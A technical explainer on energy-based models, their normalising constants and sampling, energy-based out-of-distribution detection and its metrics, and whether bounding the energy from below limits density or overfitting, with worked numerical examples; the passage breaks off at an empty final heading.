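# Energy-based models with energies bounded from below, and their use in detecting out-of-distribution inputs

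## Energy, density and out-of-distribution detection

An energy-based model (EBM) is a statistical model that gives every input, such as an image, a sentence or a sensor reading, a number called its energy. Inputs with lower energy are more probable under the model. Researchers fit the energy to a set of training examples, usually with a neural network, and can then generate new examples by searching for inputs with low energy. They can also use the energy for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, since an input with unusually high energy may not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are called in-distribution.

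In most designs the energy can be any real number. Chen (2026) writes in the introductory textbook *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that it "need not be positive, bounded, or normalised". Other designs build the energy from a quantity such as a squared distance, which cannot drop below zero whatever parameters training produces. One argument for such a lower bound is that it stops the model from assigning ever more density to the training examples, and so discourages overfitting. How the bound changes the model depends on how the energy is converted into a probability and on how training shapes it. So does whether the energy, bounded or not, separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

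### From energy to probability

An EBM with energy function E(x) has the density

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The numerator, exp(−E(x)), is the unnormalised density. It is positive for any finite energy and grows as the energy falls. The partition function Z is the integral of the numerator over all inputs, so dividing by Z makes the density integrate to one. When there are finitely many possible inputs, Z is a sum.

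The upper half of the table shows the arithmetic for three states, A, B and C, with energies 0, 1 and 3. The lower half repeats it after subtracting 10 from every energy.

| | A | B | C | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| exp(−E) | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 1.418 |
| Probability | 0.7054 | 0.2595 | 0.0351 | |
| Energy minus 10 | −10 | −9 | −7 | |
| exp(−E) | 22,026 | 8,103 | 1,097 | 31,226 |
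| Probability | 0.7054 | 0.2595 | 0.0351 | |

The unnormalised densities are about 22,000 times larger in the lower half, but the probabilities are identical. Adding a constant c to every energy multiplies each exp(−E), and therefore Z, by exp(−c), so the factor cancels. Only differences between energies affect the probabilities.

Rescaling the energies does change the distribution. Many authors write the density with exp(−E(x)/T), where T > 0 is the temperature. At T = 2 the three probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and at T = 0.5 they become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution, and lowering it concentrates the distribution on the states with the least energy. If a paper omits T, then T = 1.

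Z is easy to compute by hand for three states. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each a list of 3,072 numbers, Z is an integral over 3,072 dimensions. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) remark in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* that numerical integration often takes too much computation even in four or five dimensions. This difficulty comes from letting any neural network serve as the energy.

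### How training shapes the energy

The standard way to fit a density is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. The normalizing constant Z can't be left out of this calculation, as Gutmann and colleagues show with the energy x²/(2σ²), which belongs to a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Without Z, fitting only lowers the energy of the data, and the best σ is infinite whatever the data are, because the energy of every point approaches zero as σ grows. The term −log Z falls as σ grows, which keeps the estimate finite.

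Although Z itself is out of reach, its effect on training is not. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Taking logarithms of the density gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

The derivative of log Z is (1/Z) times the derivative of the integral, and moving the derivative inside the integral gives

∇ log Z = ∫ [exp(−E(x)) / Z] · (−∇E(x)) dx.

The bracket is just p(x), so ∇ log Z is minus the average of ∇E(x) over inputs that the model itself generates. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

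(average of ∇E over the model's samples) − (average of ∇E over the data).

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of the training data and raises the energy of inputs drawn from the model, called negative samples. Training reaches equilibrium when the two averages in the gradient are equal.

Suppose the energies of the three states are free parameters and the data contain A, B and C with frequencies 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The gradient for each energy is the model's probability minus the data's frequency: +0.2054 for A, −0.1405 for B and −0.0649 for C. A gradient step raises the energy of A, even though A is the most common state in the data, because the model gives it too much probability. The gradients add up to zero, so the step does not change the average energy.

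Maximizing likelihood does not favor any particular overall level of energy, and in a neural network, where all inputs share the same weights, that level can drift during training. When Du and Mordatch (2019) trained EBMs on images in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, the energy gap between data and negative samples held steady, but the energies drifted to numerically unstable values. They added a weak penalty on squared energies to keep the values near zero.

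### Drawing the negative samples

The formula needs samples from the model, and an EBM offers no direct way to draw them. Practitioners usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that start from some input and repeatedly change it at random, under rules that make the resulting chain of inputs settle into the desired distribution. These rules need only energy differences, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains for the Metropolis-Hastings method, which accepts or rejects each proposed move according to a ratio of densities, from which Z cancels. In the three-state example, with proposals equally likely in both directions, the sampler always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B with probability exp(−1), about 0.37.

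For images most researchers use Langevin sampling, which exploits the slope of the energy. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, write the update as

x_new = x − (ε²/2) · ∇ₓE(x) + ε · z,

where ∇ₓE(x) is the gradient of the energy with respect to the input, ε is a step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the image downhill in energy. The noise keeps it from simply sliding into the nearest valley and staying there. Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of the slope. Under some regularity conditions the chain's distribution converges to p(x) as the step size goes to zero and the number of steps to infinity.

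Running chains close to that limit for every parameter update would take too much compute, so practitioners run short chains from carefully chosen starting points. Contrastive divergence starts each chain at a training example and runs a few steps. Persistent contrastive divergence continues each chain from where it ended at the previous update. Du and Mordatch extended the persistent scheme with a replay buffer, a store of past samples. Each of their chains starts from a random entry in the buffer 95% of the time and from uniform noise otherwise. After a fixed number of Langevin steps, the end points serve as negative samples for one update and go back into the buffer. A sample can therefore accumulate far more steps than are run in any single update, while the occasional start from noise adds new samples to the buffer.

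In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained image models with chains of only 100 steps from pure noise and obtained realistic, varied images. When they ran the chains for much longer, the images became oversaturated, with energies well below those of the real data. Long chains had the same effect in the earlier models they examined, regardless of the starting points or architecture. Such an energy function can generate realistic images in 100 steps, but it models the density badly because it puts most of its probability on images that look nothing like the training set.

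Their explanation is that the network adapts to the length of the chain. With too little noise, training adjusts the slope of the energy until the steps together cover roughly the distance from a noise image to a real one. The chains travel almost in a straight line and never settle. Doubling the number of steps halves their size, and the chains still don't settle. Nijkamp and colleagues trained models whose long-run samples stay realistic, but this took carefully tuned noise, a bank of 10,000 persistent images and 500 steps per update. When they started the chains from noise instead of from the bank, they needed about 20,000 steps.

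Any energy for natural images must have many separate valleys, which creates a further difficulty. According to the companion paper *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), chains from different starting points tend to get stuck in different valleys, so their samples give little information about how much probability each valley should hold.

Training corrects the energy only at the data and where the chains end up. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and if the energy is too low, no negative sample lands there to push it up. This matters for detection because inputs from outside the training distribution are quite likely to fall in such places. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) still relies on short chains, which it describes as "an efficient but biased sampler".

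### Detection by threshold

An energy-based detector flags an input as out-of-distribution when its energy exceeds a threshold τ. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) set τ using only in-distribution data, so that the detector accepts a large fixed share of that data.

The missing Z does no harm here. For two inputs x and y under one model,

log p(x) − log p(y) = E(y) − E(x),

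so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by density in reverse, and every threshold on one corresponds to a threshold on the other. The equivalence stops at the boundary of the model. An energy of 4 under one network and an energy of 4 under another may stand for very different densities, and the same holds for one network before and after further training. A threshold has to be set afresh each time.

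Density is still only part of what an ideal detector would use. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD detection as a choice between two distributions and applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the best possible score is the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among in-distribution inputs. Energy supplies only the denominator. Ranking by energy is optimal if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, but real OOD images are not, which is one reason an input with high density may still be OOD.

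### Measuring detection and sample quality

The most common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs correctly detected against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as the detection threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. The AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

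If four in-distribution inputs have energies 1, 2, 4 and 5, and three OOD inputs have energies 3, 6 and 7, there are twelve pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input. The OOD input with energy 3 lies above two of the in-distribution inputs, and those with energies 6 and 7 lie above all four. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Adding 100 to every energy preserves the ordering, so the AUROC stays the same. The same is true of any strictly increasing transformation of the score, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) point out in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists.

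In practice, the AUROC can fall below 0.5, which means the detector usually ranks out-of-distribution inputs as more typical than in-distribution ones. Du and Mordatch trained an EBM on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested it on several kinds of out-of-distribution images. The AUROC was 1.0 for uniform noise and 0.30 for images of a single colour. Averaging over test sets can hide such differences.

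AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. In the small example, the threshold must be 5 to accept at least 95% of the four in-distribution inputs, which means all of them. The detector then also accepts the OOD input with energy 3, so FPR95 is one third. Papers differ on which class they call positive. Paplhám and colleagues use OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

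FPR95 and AUROC can disagree. Liu and colleagues compared an energy score with a classifier's highest class probability on texture images, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Energy had a better FPR95 (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%). Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) discuss this weakness of AUROC in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input.

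Researchers usually evaluate generated images with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It measures the distance between the internal features that a fixed image classifier computes for real and generated images, with each set of features summarised by its mean and covariance matrix. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, Du and Mordatch's single model scored 40.6, against 65.9 for PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, and 21.7 for SNGAN, a generative adversarial network. FID depends only on the samples, not on the energy function, so a model with short chains can have a good FID even when its energy is wrong nearly everywhere away from the samples.

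## What a lower bound on the energy restricts

If an energy satisfies E(x) ≥ 0 for every input x, then exp(−E(x)) is at most 1. Dividing by the partition function gives

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z ≤ 1/Z.

If the energy is never below zero, the unnormalised density exp(−E) is at most 1 for any parameters. The normalised density is then at most 1/Z, where the normalising constant Z depends on the parameters. A model that can make Z very small can therefore assign very high density to inputs with energies near its minimum.

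### A non-negative energy whose density has no limit

The Gaussian energy x²/(2σ²) is never negative and equals zero at x = 0 for every σ. Its partition function is σ√(2π), so the peak density is 1/(σ√(2π)).

| σ | exp(−E) at x = 0 | Z | Density at x = 0 | Energy at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.507 | 0.399 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2507 | 3.99 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02507 | 39.9 | 50 |
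| 0.001 | 1 | 0.002507 | 399 | 5,000 |

The lowest energy is zero in every row, but the peak density grows a thousandfold. Shrinking σ raises the energy everywhere except at x = 0, which reduces Z. With a small enough σ, the peak density can exceed any given value.

Extra dimensions multiply the effect. A Gaussian over the 3,072 values of a small colour image has Z = (σ√(2π))^3072. If pixels are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, Z is about 10^−1846 and the peak density is about 10^1846.

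The density can also go to infinity along a whole line or surface. Take inputs (x, y) with x between 0 and 1 and y any real number, and suppose all the data lie on the line y = 0. The energy y²/(2σ²) is zero along that line, Z is again σ√(2π), and the density on the line is 0.399/σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), a survey, describes this possibility when the energy is an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. Since that energy cannot fall below zero, the density on the data can go to infinity only if Z goes to zero, which the survey says is possible for arbitrarily flexible networks. It conjectures that such models tend to avoid this outcome in practice, but that is a claim about training, not about which densities the models can represent.

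A small Z limits the volume of inputs that can have low energy. Let A be the set of inputs with energy at most t. The integrand exp(−E(x)) is at least exp(−t) everywhere in A, so Z ≥ exp(−t) · volume(A), and the volume of A is at most exp(t) · Z. Suppose a model on a region of volume V has energy of at least 0. To reach a peak density 1,000 times that of the uniform distribution, its Z must be at most V/1000. Inputs with energy below 1 can then fill at most 0.27% of the region, so a sharply peaked model must have higher energy almost everywhere else.

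### Shifting any energy above zero

A model whose energy has no lower bound could instead lower the energy of the data, but the resulting distribution is the same because only relative energies matter, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes. More generally, a continuous energy E(x) on a closed, bounded input space always attains a minimum b. E(x) − b is then never negative, and it defines exactly the same distribution as E(x).

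For example, let E(x) = −5x for x between 0 and 1. Its minimum is −5, at x = 1, so the shifted energy is E(x) + 5 = 5(1 − x).

Many lower-bounded models use half the squared length of a vector-valued network output, ½‖f(x)‖², as the energy. This form can also represent any continuous energy on such a space. Set the first component of f to

f₁(x) = √(2(E(x) − b))

and all other components to zero. Then ½‖f(x)‖² = E(x) − b. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Energy-Based Models via Contrastive Latent Variables*, give this argument for images with pixel values from 0 to 255, although their appendix omits the minus sign in the exponent. The direction of f is free, since only its length matters. Lee and colleagues use the direction for something else, namely to predict a representation of the image learned by a second network.

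The square root causes a minor technical problem. In the example above, f₁ is √(10(1 − x)), whose slope becomes infinite at x = 1, so a network with smooth activations cannot reproduce it exactly. Shifting the energy by one unit more than necessary fixes this, because √(10(1 − x) + 2) has a finite slope everywhere and its half-square still differs from E only by a constant.

A model whose energy must stay strictly above zero can still represent any energy E with a lower bound b. In *Autoregressive Energy Machines*, Nash and Durkan (2019) pass the network's output h through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(h)), which is always greater than zero. They did this because it made training more stable. If the network outputs h = log(exp(E − b + 1) − 1), the softplus returns E − b + 1, which defines the same normalised density as E. The added 1 keeps this value above zero even where E equals b.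 Their model writes the joint density as a product of one-dimensional densities, each with its own energy and normalising constant Z. Although every unnormalised density was capped at 1, the model could still fit a checkerboard pattern, which has abrupt jumps at the edges of the squares.

Aarts, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models*, reach the same conclusion about a squared-norm energy that they use to learn distributions from physics simulations. They remark that requiring this energy to be non-negative "is not a restriction", since the normalisation is undetermined. Their inputs range over an unbounded plane, where a continuous energy need not be bounded below, so the remark holds only for densities that are bounded above. A distribution has an energy that is bounded below exactly when its density is bounded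 above. If E ≥ b, then p ≤ exp(−b)/Z. Conversely, if p ≤ C everywhere, then −log p is an energy for the distribution and is at least −log C.

The density 1/(2√x) for x between 0 and 1 fails this condition because it goes to infinity at x = 0. Its energy, ½ log x + log 2, has no lower bound there, so no shift can make it non-negative. But even without the lower bound, a network with continuous activations and finite weights cannot represent that energy on the closed interval. The lower bound excludes no distribution that such a network could otherwise express.

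Removing the floor also does not help with data that lie exactly on a thin surface. Such data have no density over the full input space, as *Energy Discrepancies* (2023) points out, so no energy, with or without a floor, can match them perfectly. The same paper assumes a floor, in the form of a uniform upper limit on exp(−E), to prove that the estimate of its training loss from random samples converges to the intended value. The loss contains only differences between energies, so adding a constant to the energy does not change it, and the value of the floor does not matter.

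### What does cap the density

A ceiling combined with a floor is enough on a bounded region. Suppose every energy lies between 0 and M and the region has volume V. Then exp(−E) is at least exp(−M) everywhere, so Z ≥ V · exp(−M) and

p(x) ≤ 1/Z ≤ exp(M)/V.

Only the width of the energy range matters, since energies between −7 and M − 7 give the same cap on the density. This cap cannot be lowered, because if the energy is 0 in a tiny ball and M everywhere else, the density in the ball approaches exp(M)/V as the ball shrinks.

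In *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, Strauss and Oliva (2021) bound the energies on both sides in a model that estimates the density of one feature given any set of others. A softplus keeps the energies above zero, and clipping keeps them at or below 30, which Strauss and Oliva found made training more stable. For a feature between 0 and 1, these bounds cap the density at exp(30), or about 10^13. If a model multiplies 784 such densities, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, the cap on the product is exp(23,520), which is so high that it hardly constrains the fit, though bounds this loose can still keep the arithmetic stable.

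Limiting the slope of the energy also caps the density, and needs no floor. An energy has Lipschitz constant L if it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Fix any point x in d-dimensional space. For every other point y,

E(y) ≤ E(x) + L‖y − x‖.

Taking exponentials and integrating over all y gives

Z ≥ exp(−E(x)) · ∫ exp(−L‖y − x‖) dy.

To evaluate the integral, divide space into thin spherical shells around x. If v_d is the volume of the unit ball, the shell of radius r and thickness dr has volume d · v_d · r^(d−1) dr. The integral is therefore d · v_d · (d − 1)!/L^d, which equals d! · v_d/L^d. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z cancels the energy at x and leaves

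p(x) ≤ L^d / (d! · v_d).

The cap is L/2 in one dimension, L²/(2π) in two and L³/(8π) in three. The energy L‖x‖ attains the cap at the origin, so no smaller cap is possible. The derivation does not depend on the absolute level of the energy, so it does not require a lower bound. The cap does not apply to the Gaussian example because the slope of its energy, x/σ², has no upper limit.

For inputs in a bounded region, the integral covers only that region, so the formula above no longer applies. The range argument gives a different cap. Two images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 are at most √3072, or about 55.4, apart, so the energy varies by at most 55.4L. Because the region has volume 1, the density is at most exp(55.4L). For L = 1 this is about 10^24, far below the peak density of 10^1846 for the Gaussian with σ = 0.1.

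Du and Mordatch limit the Lipschitz constant with spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch distances too much. They did this to keep Langevin sampling stable, since sharp changes in the gradient can disrupt it. The network's constant can still be large because its residual blocks add their input to their output, so a block can have a constant of 2 even if each of its layers has a constant of 1. Eight such blocks in a row can reach a constant of 256, for which the cap is about 10^6162.

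Squared-norm energies E(x) = ½‖f(x)‖² behave differently because their slope can grow with the energy even when the slope of f is limited. If f has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the slope of E can be as large as ℓ‖f(x)‖. Suppose also that f(x*) = 0 at some point x*. Then E(y) is at most ½ℓ²‖y − x*‖², and integrating over the whole space gives Z ≥ (√(2π)/ℓ)^d. Since x* has the lowest possible energy, zero, no input has a density above (ℓ/√(2π))^d, or about (0.399ℓ)^d. The Gaussian with σ = 1/ℓ reaches this bound at its mean.

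### What the floor does guarantee

On a region of volume V, a floor at zero gives an upper limit on Z. The integrand exp(−E) never exceeds 1, so Z ≤ V. Taking the logarithm of the density then gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z ≥ −E(x) − log V.

If the energy is never below zero, the log-density of every input x is at least −E(x) − log V, where V is the volume of the input space. This bound is easy to compute. With pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1, log V is zero and the bound is −E(x). With 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 255, log V is about 17,023. If the energy is bounded below by b instead of zero, the bound on the log-density becomes b − E(x) − log V.

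The three-state example, where the number of states replaces V, shows why the floor is essential. With energies 0, 1 and 3, the guaranteed minimum probabilities are 1/3, 0.123 and 0.017, and the true probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. If we subtract 10 from every energy and don't correct the formula for the new floor, it gives state A a minimum probability above 7,000, which is impossible.

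Because the energy is at least zero, the guaranteed log-density is never above −log V, the log-density of the uniform distribution. A model with zero energy everywhere reaches this maximum without having learned anything. The true log-density exceeds the guarantee by log(V/Z), so the gap widens as the model concentrates its probability. For the Gaussian with σ = 0.01 on an interval of length 1 centred on zero, the log-density at the peak is 3.69 and the guarantee there is 0.

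The inequality is awkward for detection because it bounds the density from below for every input, including those from outside the training distribution. If such an input has energy 0.1, its density must be at least 90% of the uniform density.

### Unbounded inputs and the partition function

All of this assumed a finite Z. A continuous energy on a closed, bounded region always has a finite Z, because exp(−E) has a finite maximum and the region has a finite volume. On an unbounded space, a lower bound on the energy does not guarantee a finite Z. For example, the energy that equals zero everywhere on the real line satisfies E ≥ 0, but the integral of exp(0) over the line is infinite.

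An energy that rises towards infinity can still have an infinite Z. With E(x) = log(1 + |x|), the unnormalised density is 1/(1 + |x|), which falls too slowly for its integral to converge. Doubling the energy gives 1/(1 + |x|)², for which Z = 2. In d dimensions, an energy of k · log(1 + ‖x‖) has a finite Z only if k exceeds d, because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. For a small image of 3,072 numbers, k would have to exceed 3,072.

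The same issue arises with text, since the set of possible strings is infinite. The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) call an energy normalizable if its Z is finite, and state that guaranteeing this can be difficult and restrictive. Suppose each of 26 letters adds the same energy c, so a string of n letters has energy cn. The 26ⁿ strings of length n together contribute (26 · exp(−c))ⁿ to Z, which is finite only if c is greater than log 26, about 3.26. At c = 3, Z is infinite even though every energy is non-negative and long strings have very high energy. At c = 4, Z is about 1.91.

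Z is finite if the energy has a lower bound that grows quadratically with distance from the origin. When E(x) ≥ a‖x‖² − C for some a > 0, exp(−E) is at most a constant multiple of a Gaussian, which has a finite integral. *Generalized Energy Based Models* (2020) proves such a bound for the sum of a Lipschitz function and a strongly convex function, which curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic. The Lipschitz function can decrease at most linearly, so the quadratic growth outweighs it far from the origin.

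Conversely, Z can be finite even when the energy has no lower bound, if one measures density relative to a Gaussian instead of to volume. Infinite-dimensional inputs such as functions require such a reference because they have no ordinary notion of volume. *Functional Adjoint Sampler* (2025) shows that Z is then finite even if the energy falls like −β‖x‖², as long as β is small enough for the Gaussian chosen. In one dimension, with a standard Gaussian as reference and energy −βx², Z is 1/√(1 − 2β), which is finite for β below ½. Combining this energy with the Gaussian's exponent gives an energy relative to volume of (½ − β)x², which is still bounded below by zero.

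If energies are clipped from above, for example at 30, then exp(−E) is at least 9.4 × 10^−14 everywhere and its integral over the real line is infinite. Strauss and Oliva's model has this problem wherever a feature is unbounded. It does no practical harm, because they estimate Z during training from 20 random points per density, drawn from a mixture of Gaussians that rarely produces points far from the data. The clipped tail would have to extend over a length of about 10^13 to add 1 to the integral.

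Du and Mordatch write that spectral normalization and their penalty on energies help keep the partition function integrable. For images, the bounded range of pixel values already does this. On an unbounded space, neither measure would be enough, since an energy of zero everywhere has no slope and incurs no penalty, yet its partition function is infinite.

### Bounds of other kinds

Several techniques have similar names or purposes but do not set an energy floor. Du and Mordatch's penalty adds α(E(x)² + E(x′)²) to the loss for each training example x and negative sample x′. It discourages large energies of either sign, but only at those inputs and with a strength set by α. If all data have energy u and all negative samples have energy w, both free to vary, the loss is u − w + α(u² + w²), which is smallest at u = −1/(2α) and w = 1/(2α). With α = 1, the data can therefore settle at −0.5, which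 a floor at zero would rule out. A model can have both a floor and this penalty. Lee and colleagues, for example, use the penalty with their squared-norm energy, setting α = 1.

Liu and colleagues' "energy-bounded learning" trains a classifier with two energy thresholds, called margins. The loss penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above one threshold and known outliers whose energy is below the other. It is zero for a familiar input below its threshold, however low the energy falls, so the margin is a soft upper limit for familiar inputs. Adding a constant to every energy leaves the model's distribution unchanged but can change the margin loss, because the thresholds stay fixed.

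A third kind of bound applies to the likelihood. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, start from a method that trains a second network, the generator, to supply the negative samples. For any generator, the average negative log-likelihood of the data is at least

(average energy of the data) − (average energy of generated samples) + (entropy of the generator),

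where entropy measures how spread out the generated samples are. The energy network is trained to minimise this expression, and minimising a lower bound can go wrong because the bound may fall to −∞ while the true loss does not. In a test on toy data, the energy of the training examples drifted steadily downwards. Geng and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the loss when they update the energy, and use the lower bound only to update the generator. A floor on the energy would have stopped the drift in the data's energy, but not the underlying problem, since the expression still goes to −∞ if the energy of the generated samples grows without limit.

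## Whether the bound prevents overfitting

A lower bound on the energy excludes almost no distribution that a network could otherwise represent, so it can affect overfitting only by changing which distribution training reaches. The argument that it prevents overfitting assumes that an overfitted model has tall, narrow peaks of density on its training points. Without a bound, training can keep raising those peaks by lowering the energy of the training points. With a bound, this stops once the points reach it. Any further gain in likelihood must then come from a smaller normalizing constant Z, which requires higher energy everywhere else and is presumably harder to learn.

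*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* states the claim most clearly. The survey predicts that models with lower-bounded energies will overfit less in practice, "albeit likely at the cost of generative quality", and suggests that this might explain their success at detecting OOD inputs. It does not test this hypothesis.

### Two kinds of overfitting

The hypothesis is about manifold overfitting, which *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from memorisation. Natural images probably lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. A density over the full space can grow without limit along that surface and still spread its probability over it in the wrong proportions.

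In the simplest example from Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, 30% of the data sit exactly at −1 and 70% exactly at 1, and the model is a mixture of two Gaussians with a shared standard deviation σ. With the correct weights, the average log-likelihood is −0.611 plus a term that grows as σ shrinks. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it is −1.194 plus the same term. The wrong model therefore has a higher likelihood than the right one if its σ is 1.8 times smaller, so a high likelihood is poor evidence of correct proportions. The example doesn't show that training must get the proportions wrong, because the correct weights still give the higher likelihood at any fixed σ. But training did get them wrong when Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues fitted an EBM to points around a circle, most of them on the right-hand side. The model learned the circle but put its highest density at the top.

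A model that memorises its training data gives new data low density, so comparing training and test likelihoods detects memorisation. The comparison doesn't detect manifold overfitting, because a new point from the same source lies on the same surface and gets the same high density. More data doesn't fix manifold overfitting either.

A floor on the energy does not seem to favour the correct proportions. In the example, the right and wrong models both satisfy the same floor. The right model has its lowest energy at 1 and a second valley at −1 that is 0.85 higher, while the wrong model has its lowest energy at −1 and a second valley at 1 that is 1.39 higher.

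The survey's expectation of worse samples follows from a theorem it proves. If the data lie on an infinitely thin set and a sequence of full-dimensional models approaches their distribution, the models' densities must come arbitrarily close to zero almost everywhere off the set and grow without limit near every point on it. Any design that guaranteed stable densities would therefore fail to learn the data. A lower bound on the energy doesn't guarantee stable densities, since Z can go to zero, but if it did discourage the spikes in practice, it would do so by making the fit worse.

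### Memorising without breaking the floor

Memorisation is easier to follow in a small discrete example. Divide the input space into 1,000 cells, and let 10 of them hold one training point each. Give the training cells energy 0, which is the floor, and every other cell energy M. Each training cell then has probability

1/(10 + 990 · exp(−M)).

Suppose that the true distribution is uniform, so test points fall in all cells equally often.

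| M | Probability of each training cell | Total for the ten | Average log-probability, training points | Average log-probability, test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1% | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 6.9% | −4.97 | −6.95 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 60% | −2.81 | −7.76 |
| 10 | 0.0996 | 99.6% | −2.31 | −12.21 |

The training cells have energy 0 in every row, but at M = 10 the model has memorised the training set almost perfectly and its fit to test points has become very poor. A lower bound on the energy does not prevent memorisation if M can grow.

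The bound can slow memorisation. Suppose each cell's energy is a separate parameter, trained by gradient ascent on the exact likelihood. When all energies are equal, the gradient, again the model's probability minus the data's frequency, is −0.099 for a training cell and +0.001 for any other. Without a floor, the energy gap between the two kinds of cell widens in proportion to 0.1, and 99% of the change comes from lowering the training cells. With a floor that the training cells have already reached, the gap widens in proportion to 0.001, as the other cells rise, so memorisation is 100 times slower in this example. The ratio holds at every later stage because 0.1 minus the probability of a training cell is always 99 times the probability of another cell.

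The hundredfold delay depends on treating every cell separately. If one weight instead sets the energy of all 10 training cells and another sets the energy of the other 990, the two gradients start out equal in size, at 0.99 each, and the floor only halves the speed. A neural network also shares weights across inputs, so the hundredfold figure is a poor guide to how it behaves. For example, if the energy is ½‖f(x)‖² and the training points are already at zero, multiplying the last layer's weights by 2.24 multiplies every energy by 5, which leaves the zeros unchanged and takes the model from M = 2 to M = 10.

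Humplik and Tkačik (2016), in *Semiparametric energy-based probabilistic models*, replace exp(−E) with exp(−V(E)) and learn the function V from the data along with the energy. If V could be any function, and each state had its own energy, then setting V to minus the logarithm of the state's frequency in the data would reproduce the training set exactly. For the 1,000 cells, this V is log 10 on the training cells and infinite elsewhere. Subtracting log 10 gives 0 on the training cells and infinity elsewhere, which is the table continued to infinite M, so the energy that memorises the training set is bounded from below.

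Humplik and Tkačik avoid this outcome by requiring V to be smooth and strictly increasing. A state can then never be more probable than one with lower energy, so V cannot single out the training examples. They tested the model on about 280,000 responses recorded from 160 neurons in a salamander's retina, with V described by 12 bins. Learning V substantially improved the likelihood of held-out responses over earlier models of comparable complexity, and the gain grew with the number of neurons. V generalised well because its flexibility was so limited. They used no explicit regularisation and attribute some of the protection against overfitting to noise in the sampled gradients.

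### The gradient at the floor

One part of the argument survives. Let J be the Jacobian of f in the parameters, that is, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. By the chain rule, the gradient of the energy ½‖f(x)‖² in the parameters is

∇E(x) = Jᵀf(x).

The gradient with respect to the weights is zero wherever f(x) is zero. Its length is at most ‖J‖ · √(2E(x)), where ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector. A training point with energy 8 has an f of length 4, and a point with energy 0.02 has an f of length 0.2. If J is similar at both, the gradient at the well-fitted point is about 20 times smaller.

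An energy taken directly from a network's single output has no such factor, so maximum likelihood lowers the energy of well-fitted and poorly fitted points with the same weight. A softplus output behaves more like the squared norm, since its gradient carries the factor 1 − exp(−E), which is about 0.02 at E = 0.02 and almost 1 at E = 8. Both designs give poorly fitted points more weight in training, which could plausibly make a network less likely to sharpen peaks it has already formed.

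The same formula also strengthens the push on negative samples with high energy. In the cell example with squared-norm energies and the training cells at zero, M grows 2M times as fast as it would under a hard cut-off at zero. At M = 10 that is 20 times as fast, which makes up for a good part of the hundredfold delay. Once the energy of the data reaches the lower bound, their term in the gradient is zero, but training continues until the negative samples' term is zero as well. With separate cells, that happens only as M goes to infinity. In a network, updates that raise the energy elsewhere also change f at the training points, and then the pull on them returns.

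The parametrisation changes the path of training even when it doesn't rule out any distribution. In discussing their squared-norm energy, Aarts and colleagues warn that different forms of the energy may need different hyperparameters.

### Other ways to control overfitting

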